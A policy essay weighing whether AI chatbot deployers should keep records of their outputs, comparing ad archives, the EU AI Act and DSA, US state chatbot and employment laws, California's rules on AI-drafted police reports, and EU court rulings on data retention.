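Online advertising had this problem before chatbots did. A political party that buys a television spot shows it to everyone watching, including its opponents and journalists. On Facebook, an advertiser could choose an audience by age, place and interests, and people outside that audience had no reason to know the ad existed.

In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts probably run from Russia had spent roughly $100,000 on about 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017. The buyer was the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts. Many of the ads were about race, immigration or guns, and most did not mention the presidential election or a candidate. Facebook estimated that about 10 million Americans had seen at least one. In May 2018, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published the ads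 with information about whom they had targeted.

No law had required Facebook to keep those ads. Congress could examine them because the company had stored them for its own purposes and could still match them to the accounts that paid. The public couldn't see them while they were running, when somebody might have answered them, and public archives are meant to fix that problem. The Honest Ads Act, a bill introduced in October 2017, would have required large American platforms to keep a public file of political ads, but Congress never passed it. Facebook, Google and Twitter opened their own archives in 2018. Facebook's archive keeps each political ad for seven years, with ranges for its cost and audience size and a breakdown of viewers by age, gender and location.

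### What EU law requires

The EU went further with Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to all ads, political or not, on platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must keep every ad in a public, searchable archive while it runs and for one year afterwards. The archive may not contain personal data about people who saw the ad or could have seen it.

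A second law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires publishers of all sizes, including newspapers and broadcasters, to attach a notice to each political ad. The largest platforms must also keep the ad and its notice in their archives for seven years.

| | FCC political file | DSA, Article 39 | Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ad itself | No | Yes | Yes, in the largest platforms' archives |
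| Who it was for and who paid | Yes | Yes | Yes, including who controls the sponsor |
| Money | Price of the airtime | No | Amount spent and origin of the funds |
| Audience | Date and time of broadcast | Main targeting criteria; number of people reached | Targeting criteria; views where available |
| Period | 2 years | 1 year after the ad last ran | 7 years after the ad last ran |

Article 39 has an exception that weakens it as evidence. If a platform removes an ad because it seems illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the archive must omit the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer, and give the reason for removal instead. This prevents people from being defrauded by an ad they find in the archive. But it also prevents researchers from seeing the ads most likely to have done harm. A regulator that wants to see them must ask the platform, and Article 39 doesn't require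 the platform to keep a private copy.

The Commission issued its first decision finding a breach of the DSA on 5 December 2025. It fined the social network X €120 million for three failings, including an ad archive that was neither transparent nor reliably accessible (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X got 90 working days to present a plan for fixing the archive, according to GRC Report's *Europe Begins Digital Services Act Enforcement with X Fine*. Also on 5 December, the Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok to show full ads, update its archive faster and give more information about targeting. TikTok has between two and 12 months to carry them out, depending on the promise, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

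The Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and took almost two years to decide it. An ad that last ran that day could have been removed from even a perfect archive a year before the decision. The Commission didn't need old ads to show that the archive was faulty, but anyone investigating the ads themselves would have had to copy them before they were removed.

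National authorities enforce most of the political advertising regulation and can impose fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. The regulation's most visible effect came before they could impose those fines, when Google and Meta announced that they would stop carrying political ads in the EU. Google made its announcement in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both blamed legal uncertainty and practical difficulty. In September 2025 the Irish writer Liz Carolan reported that Google also appeared to have deleted its archive of EU political ads going back to 2018.

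Google and Meta were probably more worried by the regulation's broad definition of political advertising and its requirement for separate consent before a publisher can use personal data to target it. They had already run political ad archives voluntarily for seven years, so archives alone don't explain the withdrawal. The withdrawal still reduced transparency in one respect, because campaigns can carry on with ordinary posts, which ad archives don't cover. If an AI rule combined record-keeping with many other duties, a deployer might likewise withdraw its chatbot and send customers to staff whose conversations nobody records.

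### How complete the archives are

*A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) found serious gaps in the first year or so of Facebook's American archive. More than half of the pages that had run political ads had never disclosed who paid for them. Facebook relied on advertisers to declare themselves, and it was often slow to notice when they didn't.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) tested that step in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, using ads that the advertiser had not declared as political, where Facebook had to decide for itself. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more political ads than it detected. In the United States, 55% of the ads it detected as political were not. An archive limited to one topic will miss ads that nobody recognises as being about that topic. Article 39 avoids this weakness because it covers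 every ad.

A comprehensive archive is not necessarily usable. In *Full Disclosure*, Mozilla and CheckFirst (2024) tested the archives of 11 companies under the DSA and judged none of them fully functional. They thought X's was the worst. Researchers could not browse it or filter it by keyword, and had to request a spreadsheet for a named advertiser.

Checking an archive for missing ads is harder than checking whether its search box works. An auditor needs a separate sample of ads that people saw, usually collected by software that volunteers install. If a volunteer saw an ad that isn't in the archive, the archive is incomplete. This method works because many people see the same ad. When each person gets a different text, an auditor can check only whether the volunteers' own outputs are there, and the deployer could pass while omitting any number of other people's outputs.

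### When every output is unique

An ad archive saves space and protects privacy because it stores one ad that thousands of people saw. Suppose the mortgage lender has an AI system write a separate ad for each person. One begins, "Now that the divorce is final, you may want a smaller place near Daniel's school." Removing the woman's name would hardly help, since her neighbours could identify her from the school and the divorce. Article 39 requires platforms to publish an ad's content but forbids them to publish recipients' personal data, and a platform can't comply with both rules for this ad.

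Publishing chatbot answers poses a greater privacy risk, because the answers respond to what the person has just said and would reveal much of it. A public archive of text written for one person therefore has to contain something other than the text itself. A lender, for example, could publish its templates, representative examples from groups of similar outputs, or counts.

Publishing the template is enough when software only fills in blanks. If every customer gets the same letter with a different name and interest rate, a reader can learn nearly everything from the letter and the rule for setting the rate. A language model's closest equivalent to a template is its hidden instructions and the documents it may use. Publishing these would expose an instruction to steer older customers towards an expensive product, but not a false claim the model made up or a difference in treatment that nobody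 asked for. In the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues, for example, the researchers gave no instruction to recommend fewer stocks to women. Deployers will also object that rivals could copy their instructions and fraudsters could study them for weaknesses.

In grouping, or clustering, software converts each output into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, puts outputs with similar numbers together, and publishes an example from each group with the personal details removed. A reader might learn that 4,000 customers got one kind of answer and 900 got another. But the software may treat two texts as similar when they differ in the one respect that matters. "Fix your rate for two years" and "fix your rate for ten years" have almost the same words and could easily end up in one group. A dangerous answer that only three people received may not form a group at all, and if it does, publishing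 an example could identify one of them. The deployer would also choose how finely to divide the outputs, and could do so in a way that hides an embarrassing group.

Of the substitutes, counts are the most promising for detecting unequal treatment. The lender could publish how many customers its chatbot advised to fix for two, five or ten years, by age group, sex and region. This would reveal a gap between men and women without releasing any private text. Such figures exposed a gap in advertising in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), for which Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook job ads with identical targeting. Facebook's software showed the ads for lumber work to an audience that was 90% male and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. The breakdown of who saw each ad revealed this difference, but the targeting criteria required by Article 39 would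 not have.

Counts miss harms that nobody expected, because somebody has to decide beforehand which recommendations and groups to count. A lender may not know its customers' ethnicity, and asking for it to test for discrimination means collecting more sensitive data. Counts can also reveal a gap without explaining it, because the explanation depends on what customers requested.

All of these substitutes depend on the deployer to summarise its own conduct honestly, and outsiders can't check the summary without the outputs. This is a good reason to combine the two proposals. The lender would keep the full outputs privately for, say, three months and publish counts every month. A regulator could select some of the counts, request the outputs behind them and recalculate the counts before the lender deletes the outputs. Researchers and rivals would watch the public figures for patterns that no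 single customer could notice. A borrower who discovered after two years that her advice had been bad would find only the counts, unless someone had asked the lender to keep her conversation before it was deleted.

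## The case for logging only specified high-risk uses

A narrower rule would apply only where an AI system helps decide something serious, such as who gets a job or a loan, or whom the police stop. Organisations would have to log those uses but not ordinary conversations. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, and several American states have similar rules.

The argument for logging only specified high-risk uses begins with what a person stands to lose. A rejected job applicant has suffered a definite loss on a known date. She may have a legal right to challenge the decision, but that right is hard to use without a record of how the employer's software scored her. Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe has nothing to challenge, and storing their conversations would expose them to leaks and searches for almost no benefit.

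Decisions are also easier to compare than conversations. A screening tool gives every applicant a score or a rank, so an investigator can sort thousands of results by age or sex and see which groups did badly. Employers, banks and police forces already keep files on the people they assess, so the rule would mostly add to those files.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act uses two annexes to identify high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration, and essential services such as credit and public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

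Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. The period can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

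None of the three articles requires a log to contain the text of an output. Article 12 lists the required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Suppose the police run cameras at a railway station to look for wanted people. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the images that produced a match, and who checked the result. If the police stopped a man by mistake, he could find out which image led to the stop and who confirmed the match. The list doesn't require the police to log the faces of people who walked past without a match.

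For every other high-risk use, the Act largely leaves the provider to decide which events are relevant. The log of a system that ranks job applicants might show the time, the software version and an applicant's number, but not the system's written explanation of the applicant's rank. A cautious provider may keep that explanation too, since no one can monitor the quality of text that wasn't saved.

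These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the regulation also lets the European Commission limit certain requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for some Annex I products where product safety law already gives equal or better protection.

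### Chatbots outside the Act

Annex III includes systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, so the software that scores a lender's mortgage applicants is high-risk. But the Act doesn't require the lender to log what its chatbot tells customers, even if it recommends a two-year fixed rate to one and a ten-year fixed rate to another, unless the chatbot also helps to assess applicants. General assistants, companion chatbots and customer service bots are usually outside the high-risk category too. Their providers have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but that duty doesn't require them to record the conversation.

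Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A general assistant that its provider sells for writing and research can therefore stay outside the category even if people use it for many other tasks. But if a recruiter uses the assistant to rank job applicants, he changes its purpose, and the Act treats him as the provider of a high-risk system. He becomes responsible for building logging into software he doesn't control, and he probably won't know that he is. A regulator could enforce the duty only after discovering how he had used the assistant.

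### State rules on jobs, loans and housing

California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, contain the clearest duty to keep outputs. Employers must keep an automated decision system's input and output data for four years. The rules cover software that screens CVs, scores interviews or directs job ads at particular groups. If a chatbot interviews an applicant and gives her 61 out of 100, the employer must keep her answers and the score. The regulations don't require incident counts or risk assessments.

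Colorado has moved away from the European model. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, but repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts, and focuses on notices and explanations for consumers. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though the law firm warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

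The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after a decision on matters such as work, housing, lending or insurance. The law's examples of these records are version identifiers, lists of software changes, and notes on changes that reduce risk, but not the output.

Colorado deployers may have to keep outputs anyway, because consumers could request them. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would let a person who received an unfavourable decision ask for her final score, rank or recommendation and for every input about her. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a larger deposit because software put her risk of damaging the property at 82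 out of 100. He would have to tell her the number, which he couldn't do if he had deleted it. If she asked for a person to review the decision, he would also have to record who reviewed it, what evidence the reviewer had, and why the decision stood or changed.

This right helps only people who already know they did badly. The tenant learns her own score but not the scores of tenants who paid less, so she can't tell whether the software treats people like her worse. The attorney general could investigate, but the law doesn't clearly require landlords to keep the scores of tenants who had no complaint.

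The Colorado law also excludes advertising, search and "differentiated product recommendations", and the last of these probably covers the mortgage chatbot's advice. A chatbot that gives information is outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. A company can easily write such a policy. The condition on configuration and intent matters more, but an investigator would need evidence of how the company actually used the chatbot.

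### Companion chatbots

State laws on companion chatbots cover conversation itself, and twelve states had passed one by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) sorts their main duties into four groups, none of which is record-keeping: telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, and not letting bots pose as licensed professionals.

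Some of these laws require statistics instead. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires annual reports to state authorities, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the reports must not contain personal information. Colorado's chatbot law also requires an annual report, with measurements of how well a company's safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A count of referrals can show that a safeguard is active, but it omits what the chatbot said before each referral and every conversation in which the software missed the danger.

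California's second law, SB 1119, goes further. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. Like SB 243, it defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do rather than how a company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because they can remember a user and meet social needs. Customer service bots, including the mortgage lender's, are exempt.

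*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) imposes most of its duties on companies that let children use their chatbots. From July 2027, a company must document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Larger companies must also have an independent audit, by 2029 for chatbots already on offer, and further audits every two years. For as long as the chatbot is in use and five years afterwards, they must keep the documents that the auditor needs. These documents concern the company's policies and tests, and the law doesn't specify that they include children's conversations.

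A separate duty covers conversations, but only after the company has notified a parent of an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. The company must then preserve for at least three years any record of a conversation that indicates self-harm or a risk of it. The law also lets a company respond to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent. Under a literal reading, that response doesn't trigger the duty to keep the conversation.

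The duty also applies only to records that still exist. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days may have nothing left when it learns of a death two months later. If it deliberately destroys a conversation it should have preserved, the penalty is at most $15,000 per affected child, and parents can't sue under this law for the destruction itself. A damaging transcript could cost the company far more in court. Other rules against destroying evidence still apply and are probably the stronger deterrent.

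| Law | Output records | Incident counts | Risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | Yes, for 4 years | No | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not expressly; the draft rules would give some consumers access to scores and inputs | No | No |
| California SB 243 | No | Yes, in annual reports | No |
| Colorado chatbot law | No | Measurements of safeguards, in annual reports | No |
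| California SB 1119 | Only children's conversations about self-harm, after a trigger, for 3 years | No | Yes |

### Police reports written with AI

California's SB 524 specifies much more exactly what an agency must keep. The law is mainly a response to software such as Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon launched in 2024. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model uses the transcript to draft an account of the incident. The officer edits the draft, fills in missing details and signs it. Supporters say this saves time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025).

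Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, didn't store its drafts. Once an officer copied the text into the department's system and closed the window, the original was gone. In a 2025 investigation, EFF argued that Axon had deliberately designed the product to obscure which parts the AI wrote. An Axon product manager had said publicly that the company chose not to keep drafts because they would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Departments had a log showing that an officer had used the tool on a case, but some told the investigators they couldn't search for all the reports written with it.

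Suppose a report states that a suspect threw a bottle at an officer, but on the recording the suspect says, "I dropped it." The model may have garbled the transcript, or the officer may have changed the word. An event log shows only that the officer generated a draft at 11:40 p.m., not what the draft said. If the draft said "threw", the software made the mistake and the officer missed it. If it said "dropped", the officer changed the word and would have to explain why. Knowing which happened could decide whether a jury believes the officer, and would help the department decide whether to fix the software or investigate him.

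Mistakes in a police report can have serious consequences because many people in the justice system rely on it. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said that police narratives too often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors. In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI.

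The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025) requires the agency to keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and any footage the software worked from. The report must name the AI program and include the officer's signed confirmation that the facts are correct. An investigator can then compare the recording, the draft and the signed report.

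The law also states that a draft is not an officer's statement, so an officer who corrects the software's mistake shouldn't have to explain in court why he seemed to change his story. This removes one of the better reasons for not keeping drafts.

SB 524 still leaves gaps. It covers only the first draft, so if the officer rejects it and generates another, the agency can discard the second one. The audit trail must identify the footage, but this law doesn't require the agency to keep it. The law also doesn't require the agency to record the model version or the hidden instructions. Without those records, a defence lawyer who can show that the software wrote "threw" in her client's case might not be able to show that an update in March caused the same error in hundreds of others.

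The AI Act might not have required even this much. Its list of police uses includes software that evaluates the reliability of evidence or assesses the risk that someone will offend, but a tool for writing reports doesn't clearly fit any item. California did better because its legislators named one product type and one document. A narrow rule can still set strict requirements for content, so the AI Act could have covered only some uses without relying on event logs.

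### Harms that are not on the list

Lawmakers can list only the harms they can foresee. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its list of high-risk uses has no entry for companion chatbots. Such lists would probably also miss the gender gap that Choukhmane and colleagues found in investment recommendations. A general assistant that suggests fewer stocks to women isn't deciding whether to lend to them, so it is outside the EU's credit category, and Colorado exempts product recommendations.

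Supporters reply that lawmakers can extend a list when a new harm appears. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, provided they belong to one of the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. California's governor signed SB 1119, which the state senate had approved 39 to 0, only eleven months after signing SB 243.

The reply is convincing for harms that become public through other evidence, as the harm to teenagers did through lawsuits and their families' copies of conversations. It is less convincing for harms that only records would reveal. When the Commission considers adding a use, it must weigh, among other factors, the harm that the use has already caused, as shown by reports or documented allegations, but companies don't have to log unlisted uses. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems, and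 of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, to report serious incidents, but they can report only the harm they learn about. A use that harms people in ways that are hard to notice may therefore never produce the evidence needed to put it on the list.

Extending a list also can't recover records that companies never kept. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and California's duty to preserve conversations like his begins in July 2027. Lawmakers can also shrink a list or delay the duties attached to it. Colorado repealed its high-risk category before applying it, and the EU postponed its logging duties by a year or more shortly before they were due to take effect.

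Defining covered systems by what they can do, as California does with companion chatbots, makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules through careful marketing. But it also brings in general assistants, where people have the private conversations that supporters of a narrow rule wanted to exempt. SB 1119 limits the intrusion by requiring a company to keep a conversation only after signs of serious harm appear. It also requires companies to accept incident reports from outsiders, and the attorney general must open a public complaint channel by January 2028. Complaints could reveal a new kind of harm without anyone storing every conversation in advance, but only if the people affected, or someone close to them, can recognise it.

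## The case against a general mandate: delete by default, preserve on order

Opponents of a general mandate want deployers to delete each conversation once they no longer need it, and to keep particular conversations longer only if a court or authority orders them to. They don't want deployers to store conversations just in case a problem with one turns up later.

Suppose a woman asks a general assistant whether a lump in her breast is likely to be cancer, and a week later asks how to leave her husband without losing the house. Nobody suspects her or the company of anything. Under a general retention duty, the company would have to keep both conversations for years, along with those of millions of other people. A thief could steal them, an employee could read them, and anyone who bought the company would get them. Her husband's lawyer could ask a court for hers in the divorce.

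Encryption and access controls reduce these risks, but only while the company maintains them, and it may have new owners by the time somebody wants the data. Once a conversation is deleted, nobody can steal, sell or seize it. Retention can also do harm even if nothing leaks, because a woman who expects the company to keep her questions may decide not to ask about a lump she has found.

A general duty would also rule out some of the most private designs. If a chatbot runs entirely on the user's phone, or encrypts conversations so the provider can't read them, the provider has no readable record to give a regulator.

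### Minimisation and storage limits in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already favours deletion. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation principle allows the company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a fixed period. The mortgage lender could probably justify keeping a conversation until the customer's deadline for complaining had passed, but not keeping it in case it proved useful later.

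These principles alone can't rule out a retention duty. The GDPR lets companies use personal data to comply with a legal obligation, and people can't insist on erasure while the obligation lasts. If a law requires the lender to keep conversations for five years, complying with that law becomes a purpose for keeping them, and five years becomes the necessary period. But the law itself must be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The EU's highest court has spent more than a decade deciding what that means for telephone and internet records.

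### Four rulings on telephone and internet records

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep data about all their customers' communications for six months to two years, so that police could use it to investigate serious crime. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid.

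The Court applied the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which a law that limits a right must leave the essence of that right intact, serve a genuine public interest, and interfere no more than is strictly necessary. The directive left the essence of privacy intact because companies did not keep the content of communications, according to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). It also served a genuine public interest, fighting serious crime. It failed on necessity because it covered all persons "in a generalised manner" (quoted in Just Security), including people with no connection to any crime. It also let police see the data without a court's approval.

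Many countries had similar laws, and the Court considered Sweden's and Britain's in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016). The British rules allowed the government to require up to 12 months' retention, again without content, according to Scottish Legal News' *Indiscriminate retention of data precluded under EU law, Luxembourg rules*. The Court held that countries could not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. They could require targeted retention to fight serious crime if they limited the data, people and means of communication to what was strictly necessary, according to the Court's press release, *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016). For example, a country might target suspects' contacts or an area with a lot of serious crime.

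The Court allowed some exceptions in October 2020, in a case brought by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and others. A government facing a serious threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. To fight serious crime, governments could also require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The Court still considered this a serious interference with privacy, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI*. Governments could also order companies to preserve data they already held if a serious crime had occurred or was reasonably suspected. Opponents of a general mandate want a similar arrangement for AI conversations.

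La Quadrature du Net returned to the Court over a French scheme that used IP addresses to identify people who shared copyrighted files. In the press release *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024), the Court says that countries may require general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, subject to conditions. Companies must keep these addresses apart from other data, with what OPI, the Greek copyright office, calls a "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life.

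eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes this as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. The claimants were angrier, and La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls it "a major U-turn" that makes mass surveillance of the internet possible. That goes too far, since the ruling did not remove the limits on keeping everyone's traffic and location data.

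| Type of data | Can an EU country make companies keep everyone's? |
|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Only for a limited time, against a serious threat to national security |
| IP addresses | Yes, for a limited time; for minor crimes, only if kept apart from other data |
| Subscribers' names and contact details | Yes |
| Content of communications | None of the four cases concerned a duty to keep it |

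### Whether the rulings apply to chatbots

An output record contains content, so it can reveal far more than a list of calls. A phone record might show that a woman rang a cancer clinic, while a chatbot's record would show what she was afraid of. The EU Court of Justice found that the 2006 Data Retention Directive respected the essence of the right to privacy only because companies did not keep content, so a general duty to store conversations might fail that test. In *Schrems*, a 2015 case about data transfers to the United States, the Court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of that right. A retention duty could avoid this problem if the deployer kept the records and regulators could see only selected ones.

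The mortgage lender, however, is a party to the conversation, unlike a phone company carrying messages between other people. It has already received everything the customer typed and may need some of it to do its work. *Tele2 Sverige* and the later rulings interpret a directive that protects messages from outsiders and usually doesn't apply to a company that is the other party. A regulator would also be checking the lender's conduct, while the police in the earlier cases were investigating the people whose data the companies kept.

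MiFID II already requires some firms to record the content of client calls, but it covers one kind of business and firms must warn clients first. A similar duty for mortgage chatbots would probably survive a court challenge. A duty covering every chatbot would be much more vulnerable, because it would apply to everyone without distinction, as the 2006 directive did. Its purpose would also be a weaker justification, since the Court has generally accepted serious intrusions only to fight serious crime or protect national security.

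### Legal limits on how long companies keep chats

The European rulings don't bind American states, where privacy groups are asking legislators to limit storage directly. State chatbot bills include requirements for data minimisation and encryption, and bans on selling chat logs, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026).

Some of these bills follow a model written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. In January, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposed a retention cap of 10 years. By June, Winters and colleagues had cut the cap to five. According to Fairplay, legislators had introduced the model in seven states by the time it reached Congress as H.R. 9619.

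Five years is a long time for a privacy cap, and it equals the basic period for which MiFID II makes firms keep recordings. A provider could delete conversations much sooner, or keep them longer if it needed them to comply with the bill or if another law required it. A state could therefore adopt both the cap and a retention duty, and the retention duty would take priority.

The model's limit on government access may matter more than its cap. A government body could compel a provider to hand over chat logs only with a wiretap warrant, which American police can usually get only when investigating certain listed crimes. If a state adopted this clause unchanged, a consumer regulator investigating the lender's mortgage advice might have no way to demand the conversations.

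New Jersey's bill A5607 shortens the cap to two years. According to its official statement, reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), the bill makes an exception where another law requires longer retention. It covers customer service bots and general assistants as well as companions. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and an Assembly committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was still with the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). It would then need to pass both chambers and go to the governor.

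The official statement also says providers must "retain" users' chat logs in a portable format so that users can download them at any time. Read literally, this would require companies to keep every conversation until the two-year cap, which would turn a privacy bill into a general mandate. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because the model bill gives users access only to logs the provider has kept. The legislature should fix the wording before passing the bill.

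The privacy groups want liability rules as well as less storage. The January model would make a provider liable for injuries its chatbot causes even if the provider had taken all reasonable care, and A5607 takes the same approach. In testimony for the bill, EPIC called this liability framework "equally important" to the privacy protections. Its reason, given in *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*, is that the major companies "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits".

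Under stricter liability, an injured user would not have to prove that the company was careless, but she would still have to prove that the chatbot caused her injury, which is hard without a record of the conversation. Companies would also have a new reason to keep conversations, because a log might show that the chatbot was not to blame. The model bill therefore encourages some of the storage it is meant to limit.

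### Preservation orders and the case of Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. In January 2026, the European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, though the Commission had not yet opened an investigation into the chatbot (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*).

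The Commission was able to move quickly partly because it was extending a 2025 order about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* reports that the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. Vergnolle treated the case as undecided on 3 December, so the order could expire before the case ends unless the Commission extends it again.

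The case shows that an authority can order preservation before it has proved anything, or even opened a formal investigation. But the images spread publicly on X, where anyone could see the problem. X's reports would not have alerted the Commission. The Digital Services Act requires the company to assess the risks of its service every year, and according to Vergnolle none of its three reports mentioned Grok. If Grok had given bad advice to thousands of people in private, the Commission might not have known to order preservation.

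Preservation orders can also intrude on the privacy of people who have nothing to do with a dispute. This happened when an American court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

### Test accounts and users' own copies

Regulators could also look for problems themselves by using chatbots as customers do. In 2012, Britain's financial regulator sent mystery shoppers into banks to ask human advisers for investment advice. A regulator could put the same mortgage question to a lender's chatbot 500 times as a man and 500 times as a woman, then compare the answers. It would see what appears on the screen without storing any real customer's conversation. If it found a gap, it could order the lender to preserve the chatbot's hidden instructions and the records of real customers.

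Testing works best for common, lasting faults. An invented customer has no history with the chatbot, so a short test would miss harm that develops over months of conversation. A company that recognised the test accounts could also give them better answers.

Customers could keep the records instead. The model bill would let users download their chat logs, and the June version would also let them download the personal data the provider holds, including inferences about them. The lender's customer could then find out that the software had wrongly marked her as cautious.

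Two other New Jersey bills concern customer service chats. One would require businesses to offer customers a transcript at the end of a chat, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for a first offence, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A1982* (2026). The other would require the offer only in limited circumstances, and left a Senate committee with amendments on 5 October, according to FastDemocracy's *S 3817* (2026).

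If the deployer deletes conversations after 30 days, a transcript offered at the end of a chat is more useful than a right to download one later. But many customers won't bother to save it, and it won't contain the hidden instructions or the exact model version. A customer could also edit her copy before complaining. The deployer could detect this without keeping the text if it kept a hash of each conversation, as the software from Ojewale and colleagues does, and checked her copy against it.

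### Records deleted before anyone asks

The main objection to deleting by default is that the evidence may be gone before anyone knows to ask for it. A borrower who learns after two years that her advice was bad would have only the records she saved herself. A regulator that discovers a gap in how men and women were treated can't find out how many past customers it affected. A company that expects a lawsuit or investigation can choose a short deletion period without breaking any rule.

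Opponents reply that much of the evidence would survive anyway. Companies often keep conversations for a while to improve their products or deal with abuse, and an order can require them to preserve what is left. Tests can find a fault that is still in the system. If a customer has saved her copy, she doesn't need the company's. The law also doesn't usually demand a perfect record. When a bank employee gives mortgage advice in person, often nobody records it, and a court has to decide whose account to believe.

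The comparison with the bank employee is weaker than it looks, because the employee can testify and a colleague may have overheard, while a chatbot can't explain months later what it told a customer or why. Courts could compensate by presuming that the customer's account of a missing conversation is true. But a careful company would then keep every conversation to protect itself, and the presumption would help only customers who knew something had gone wrong. If a harm went unnoticed at the time and the chatbot has since changed, there may be no way to discover the harm once the conversation is deleted. Opponents of a mandate have to accept that loss to avoid storing everyone's conversations.

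## What past investigations actually used

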